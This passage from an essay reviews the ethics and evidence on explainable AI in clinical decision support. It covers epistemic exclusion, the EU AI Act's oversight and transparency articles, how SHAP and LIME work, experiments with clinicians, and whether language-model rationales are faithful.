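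Patients also depend on people they never meet, such as the developers who tested the system and the managers who bought it. According to Blackman and Veerapen, the literature is divided between those who base trust on seeing the reasons for an output and those who base it on openness about how developers built the system. Openness about development seems more important for trust in people outside the consulting room, because a heat map doesn't show whether a company hid a failed trial.

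### Exclusion from making knowledge

Herzog's companion paper is about epistemic oppression, the persistent exclusion of people from contributing to knowledge. It treats the exclusion of doctors and patients from making medical knowledge as wrong in itself, whereas the earlier arguments were about what explanations help achieve, such as a better diagnosis or a treatment that suits the patient. Herzog draws on the philosopher Kristie Dotson, who distinguishes three orders of epistemic oppression.

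First-order exclusion occurs when others don't give people proper credit for what they have to contribute, as when a doctor dismisses a patient's report of pain. Second-order exclusion occurs when people lack shared concepts for what they are trying to say, as with an illness that nobody has named. Third-order exclusion occurs when the accepted way of producing knowledge has no room for what some people know, so giving them more credit within that system would not be enough. Dotson holds that this order, unlike the other two, cannot be reduced to social or political oppression.

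Herzog argues that inexplicable AI may, under certain conditions, amount to third-order exclusion. It can severely hinder decisions that doctors should share with patients or with colleagues from other professions. For example, a nurse may know that a patient cannot manage the stairs at home, while a black box rates the patient's risk of returning to hospital as low. Nobody can tell whether the score already accounts for the stairs, so the nurse cannot say whether it is mistaken. If the hospital comes to treat such scores as the proper way to know who is ready to leave, the nurse's knowledge will have no obvious place in the decision.

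Herzog connects this with the World Health Organization's constitution, which defines health as complete physical, mental and social well-being rather than just the absence of disease. On that definition, medicine needs patients' knowledge of their own lives, and excluding it may hold back progress towards health in this wider sense.

The argument gives patients and staff grounds for complaint even when a system's output is correct. The nurse might be wrong about the stairs and still have reason to object to a process that could not take the observation into account. Interpretable systems can have the same problem. A points score built entirely from laboratory values would be perfectly interpretable and would still leave out the stairs, though the nurse could at least see the omission and point to it. A hospital could also keep a black box and make room for the nurse's observation by requiring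 staff to discuss the patient's home before anyone looks at the score. The "certain conditions" in Herzog's claim therefore matter a great deal, and some of them concern how the hospital works rather than how transparent the software is.

Herzog's argument also does not provide a way to weigh the wrong of excluding patients from the making of knowledge against the lives a black box could save. Most patients would probably accept some exclusion if the black box would save several lives a year.

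### The human in charge

Herzog asks for a system that gives people the grounds for its outputs and can be used accountably. The doctor should judge those grounds and choose differently where they don't suit the patient. This is a standard for good use rather than an oversight procedure, so it does not specify how long a doctor must spend reviewing the grounds, whether they must record their reasons for overriding the system, or who decides when two doctors interpret the same explanation differently.

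The European Union's AI Act is more specific in places. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine, which experiments have also found among clinicians. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, so a hospital could not simply leave it to whoever is on duty.

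Both Herzog's account and Article 14 require that the doctor be free to reject an output, but neither includes guidance for the dermatologist when a system that is right in 95% of cases contradicts them. Herrmann and colleagues want rules on how to respond to such conflicting diagnoses and on when a doctor has done enough to meet their duty. They expect these rules to differ from one use to another.

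Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Freyer and colleagues (2024) read the Act as requiring medical decision support either to be explainable by design or to use post hoc explanations, and note that ethicists have not agreed on such a requirement. The wording of Article 13 also allows a weaker reading, because the instructions for use must describe features that help explain the output only "where applicable". This suggests that some systems might comply without having any such features. A developer could argue that a well-tested black box with clear instructions about its accuracy and limits is transparent enough. Herzog would presumably want more, because such instructions would not show the grounds for recommending warfarin to the farmer.

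As of December 2026, neither article applies to medical AI yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include the triage of emergency patients. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Lawmakers postponed the rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards that would help companies comply were late.

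The two articles might not apply to medical devices at all. On 3 December 2026, the Parliament's health committee voted on a reform of the EU's rules for medical devices and diagnostic tests, but the reform is not yet law. According to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, the committee largely kept the European Commission's proposal of December 2025. The TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing organisations whose members have a commercial interest in more testing, warned on the day of the vote that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. In September it had warned, in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), that the reform could take medical devices out of the Act as a sector.

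## Whether explanations help: methods and tests with clinicians

A company that wants doctors to understand its software can build an interpretable model (a "white box") or add explanations to a black box. Adding explanations is often easier. In *On the risk of confusing interpretability with explicability*, Herzog noted that developers of black boxes, unlike developers of white boxes, have attractive, partly standardised tools for generating explanations. A black box can therefore seem more intelligible than a white box.

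Suppose a hospital is choosing between two systems that predict kidney failure. One is a black box with a colourful chart of the five most influential factors, and the other is a white-box model made of equations for how the kidneys clear the blood. Doctors might well prefer the chart, although the equations contain more information about both the model and the kidneys. Herzog called for research on tools that would make such white-box models explicable to the people who use them.

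### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

Hospitals have little reason to prefer a black box unless it is more accurate. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes that black boxes usually are more accurate. In an article about her work, The Next Web (2020) called the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, adding that much depends on the problem and the data.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, accept that simple models can do about as well as complex ones when they use a few meaningful items from a patient's record. They expect simple models to be less accurate with images and genetic sequences. A single pixel, unlike a potassium level, means nothing to a doctor by itself, so a short formula has little useful information to combine. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, still see this loss of accuracy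 as the main obstacle to interpretable models. They favour such models where developers can build them, but think that for some tasks no simple model may perform as well as the complex one.

Developers can sometimes avoid this problem by first turning raw data into familiar measurements. *Interpretable detection of left ventricular hypertrophy using commercial ECG features* (2026) used this approach to detect thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber. Its models relied mainly on wave patterns that cardiologists already use, and it concludes that interpretability need not reduce predictive performance. But its explanations came from a post hoc method, so it is better evidence for using familiar measurements than for using white-box models in the strict sense.

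London's charge of a "lethal prejudice" therefore applies more to some choices than to others. A hospital that wants a risk score based on patient records may lose no accuracy by choosing an interpretable model, but one that wants software to read lymph node scans would probably lose some.

### How post hoc explanations work

SHAP, one of the most common methods, divides a prediction among the patient's characteristics, using a rule from game theory for sharing the proceeds of a joint effort. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of returning to hospital for the average patient and a 24% risk for an 85-year-old man with weak kidneys. It would predict 16% from his age alone and 14% from his weak kidneys alone.

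If we add his age first, it contributes 6 percentage points and his kidneys contribute the remaining 8. If we add his kidneys first, they contribute 4 and his age contributes 10. SHAP averages the two orders, which gives 8 points for age and 6 for the kidneys. Together they make up the 14 points by which he exceeds the average. The doctor sees two bars on a chart, which don't show that age and weak kidneys together add more than the sum of their separate effects of 6 and 4 points.

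Another method, LIME, fits a simple linear model to the black box's behaviour around one patient. Suppose the black box predicts a higher risk when blood pressure is either very high or very low. LIME would indicate that a rise in pressure increases the risk for a patient with high pressure but reduces it for a patient with low pressure. Each explanation is roughly right for the patient concerned, but it would badly mislead a doctor who applied it to the other patient.

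### Fool's gold or a useful approximation?

Babic and colleagues call post hoc explanations "fool's gold". The explaining algorithm learns to imitate the black box's outputs, so the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced the prediction. Doctors may get "ersatz understanding", the false impression that they know how the system works. The explanations can also be unstable, because changing a few pixels in a scan may change them greatly.

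Babic and colleagues also think the link between explanations and accountability is weak. After a mistake, investigators would have only an approximation of what the system did, and if the system combined several black boxes, they would have to piece together several approximations. This is a problem for Herzog, who wants explicability to provide both intelligibility and accountability. Babic and colleagues want regulators to put more weight on clinical trials, at least for riskier devices, and less on whether anyone can explain the system.

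Joshua Hatherley, Lauritz Aastrup Munch and Jens Christian Bjerring reply in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* that the explanations are approximations, but that science often uses idealised models that are literally false. They cite an experiment in which post hoc explanations made people better at predicting how changes to a model's inputs would affect its output. A doctor who can predict that the system would have recommended a different drug if a kidney reading had been better knows something useful about the system.

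They also argue that doctors' own explanations often don't match how they reached a judgement, and that we rely on those explanations anyway. This comparison is less convincing, because we can ask a colleague follow-up questions and hold them to what they said, which we can't do with a heat map.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring acknowledge evidence against their view. In one study, explanation methods produced reassuring results even for untrained models. In another, people reported about as much trust when given explanations that offered no insight into a recommendation as when given real ones. Users' trust is therefore poor evidence that an explanation is good.

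Whether explanations help depends largely on whether anyone can tell a good one from a bad one. Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, compares post hoc explanation to translation from a language that only the translator understands, so nobody else can check the translation against the original. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, is more optimistic and lists checks that developers can make, such as applying LIME to several models trained on the same data or comparing the results of different explanation methods.

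Agreement between explanation methods is only modest evidence that an explanation is right, since the methods could share a flaw. Changing the feature in question is more informative. If a heat map suggests that a melanoma classifier responded to pen marks on the skin, developers can remove the marks from the image and see whether the label changes. They can therefore test some of what an explanation implies without understanding the model's internal workings. These checks still don't guarantee that the explanation for the next patient will be right.

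### Outputs that doctors can verify

Robbins argues that post hoc explanations have no ethical value, whether or not people can verify the output. If a system labels a mole cancerous, a doctor can check with a biopsy. The doctor then has all the control they need, and learning that the system responded to the edge of the mole adds nothing of ethical importance.

Robbins's main example of an output that nobody can verify is a hiring algorithm's choice of the best candidate. Even if that candidate does well, another might have done better. Many treatment recommendations are like this, because nobody can see how the same patient would have done on another drug. Robbins holds that in such cases we need to evaluate the considerations behind the choice, and that we cannot rely on a post hoc method to reveal them.

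The biopsy example applies only to moles that the system classifies as cancerous. Doctors don't biopsy every mole that looks harmless, so a melanoma that the system misses may go undetected for months. An explanation could help by giving the doctor a reason to biopsy the mole anyway. Similarly, a hospital can verify a prediction that a patient is safe to go home only after sending the patient home.

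Robbins makes a stronger case about treatment recommendations, and concludes that people should avoid black boxes wherever they require interpretability. Babic and colleagues reach a similar view about allocating scarce dialysis machines. They would use an interpretable model from the start and accept some loss of accuracy so that everyone can see the rules in advance. Both positions fit well with Herzog's 2021 call for better tools for white boxes, but they offer much less support to a hospital that buys a black box and adds a heat map.

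Robbins does think explanations can help researchers. If an accurate system relied on some unexpected feature of moles, researchers could investigate whether that feature is related to skin cancer. The explanation would not have to match the model perfectly, because the researchers would test the idea anyway. Babic and colleagues make the same exception. Unfaithful explanations are therefore less of a problem for Herzog's argument about feedback between research and practice than for his argument about individual treatment. A bad hypothesis wastes a researcher's time, whereas a false reason for choosing warfarin could lead a patient to take the wrong drug.

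### Experiments with clinicians

Doctors often do better with an AI system's advice, so a test of explanations has to separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes an experiment that did this with 35 neurosurgeons, who each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also had a heat map. The improvement from the prediction was statistically significant, but the further 0.8-point improvement from the heat map was not.

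Radiologists benefited more in a 2024 study by Julian Senoner and colleagues, which Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring cite as their main evidence. Radiologists who saw heat maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions in chest X-rays than those who had only the black box's output. They were also more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong, which is what Herzog hopes an explanatory interface will achieve.

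An earlier experiment, published in *JAMA* in 2023 by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, is less encouraging. It used vignettes, or short descriptions of patients, and included biased models. Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024), in *Clinicians' Voice*, cite it as evidence that explanations do not help people identify incorrect predictions. If that is generally true, doctors who are given explanations will be free to disagree with a system but no better at knowing when they should.

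These results don't necessarily conflict, because the doctors, tasks and explanations were different. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring themselves say that researchers need to find out when explanations help. Future experiments will need to include wrong advice, because when all the advice is correct, anything that makes people more willing to agree with the system will improve their accuracy. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a benefit, but its participants received only correct advice.

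The form of the explanation matters too. The most rigorous study in the 2026 review randomly assigned 118 people to one of three kinds of explanation. Two, LIME and a method called LRP, score parts of the input by their influence on the output. The third, a counterfactual, shows how the input would have to differ for the system to reach another conclusion. Counterfactuals did significantly better on understanding, trust and satisfaction. This makes sense, since people often explain things to one another this way. However, the participants were not medical experts.

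Interviews suggest that clinicians have mixed views of feature scores such as SHAP's. Röber and colleagues showed 11 Dutch clinicians feature scores, counterfactuals and an interpretable model made of short rules. They concluded that feature scores can be so simple that clinicians find them hard to believe. Heart specialists in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026) were more enthusiastic about SHAP, although one admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was. Many liked that the explanations fitted their clinical experience, and one said the most important factor was the one they would have guessed.

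That kind of approval is hard to interpret. A doctor should be reassured if a system relies on sensible factors, but a misleading explanation that happened to list the expected factors would be just as reassuring. Doctors most need explanations that reveal something wrong, and they may like those least.

### What researchers have rarely measured

Most of the evidence comes from small studies. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 evaluations of explanations in clinical decision support, which typically involved fewer than 25 clinicians. Explanations generally made clinicians more trusting and more confident in their diagnoses, but often increased their mental workload and did not match how they reason. The 2026 imaging review rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

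Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) examined 82 studies in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*. They note that researchers mostly measure understanding, trust and task performance. Only three studies looked at how people who had experienced a particular health condition dealt with explanations. This is a serious gap for Herzog, because much of his ethical argument is about what explanations do for patients. Nine studies concerned learning about medicine from a system, which is closest to his research-practice feedback.

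Researchers have rarely studied whether explanations improve patients' health. The studies with neurosurgeons and radiologists had them read images, and did not follow patients to see whether they recovered faster or kept to their treatment. Developers of new systems often acknowledge such gaps. *Machine Learning Prediction of ICU Mortality and Length of Stay* (2026) uses SHAP but does not examine how clinicians understood it, or whether the models affected decisions or patient outcomes. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* (2026), five clinicians from one institution rated SHAP explanations favourably, but the paper warns against taking this as evidence of clinical benefit.

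Herzog's claim that explicable systems lead to better health remains largely untested. A trial could test it by giving two groups of doctors the same system, with explanations for only one group, and following their patients for a year. The trial would have to be large, because any effect on health would probably be smaller than the effect on diagnosis.

### Language models that write their own reasons

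Large language models are black boxes too, and Babic, Cohen and Savulescu think it is far from clear that anyone can state the main factors behind their outputs. The models can write out reasons for their conclusions in ordinary prose, which is much easier to read than a SHAP chart, but this rationale is another output of the same black box and may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer. The rationale might give a patient's weak kidneys as the reason for recommending warfarin, because medical texts often give that reason, when something else in her record led to the recommendation.

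Babic, Cohen and Savulescu think we should care less about this. They distinguish motivating reasons, which lead to a decision, from normative reasons, which count in its favour. An appeals court considers whether a judge's stated reasons are sound and does not usually try to find out what led the judge to the decision. Similarly, a doctor could ask whether weak kidneys are a good reason to prescribe warfarin to this patient, regardless of what happened inside the model. Babic and colleagues would leave such justifications to people and are sceptical about automating them.

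This works for a single decision, but a false account can mislead people when circumstances change. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring give the example of a manager who cites lack of money when rejecting a proposal but is really worried about their own job. Finding the money would not change the manager's mind. Similarly, if the patient's kidneys recover, her doctor will expect the system to recommend a different drug, but it might not.

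The doctor can test this by changing the kidney result in a copy of the patient's record and running the system again. Babic and colleagues recommended letting users vary the inputs this way in a 2021 article. If the system still recommends warfarin, the doctor should doubt that the kidney result was the deciding reason. The test isn't conclusive, because the kidney result might have been one of several reasons that were each sufficient, but it requires no access to the model's workings.

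*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigned 101 physicians to four groups. One group received no AI advice, and the other three received a language model's standard output, a list of possible diagnoses, or its step-by-step reasoning. Comparing the groups can show which format leads to more correct diagnoses, but not whether the reasoning accurately describes how the model reached its answer. An inaccurate description could still remind a radiologist of a disease they had overlooked.
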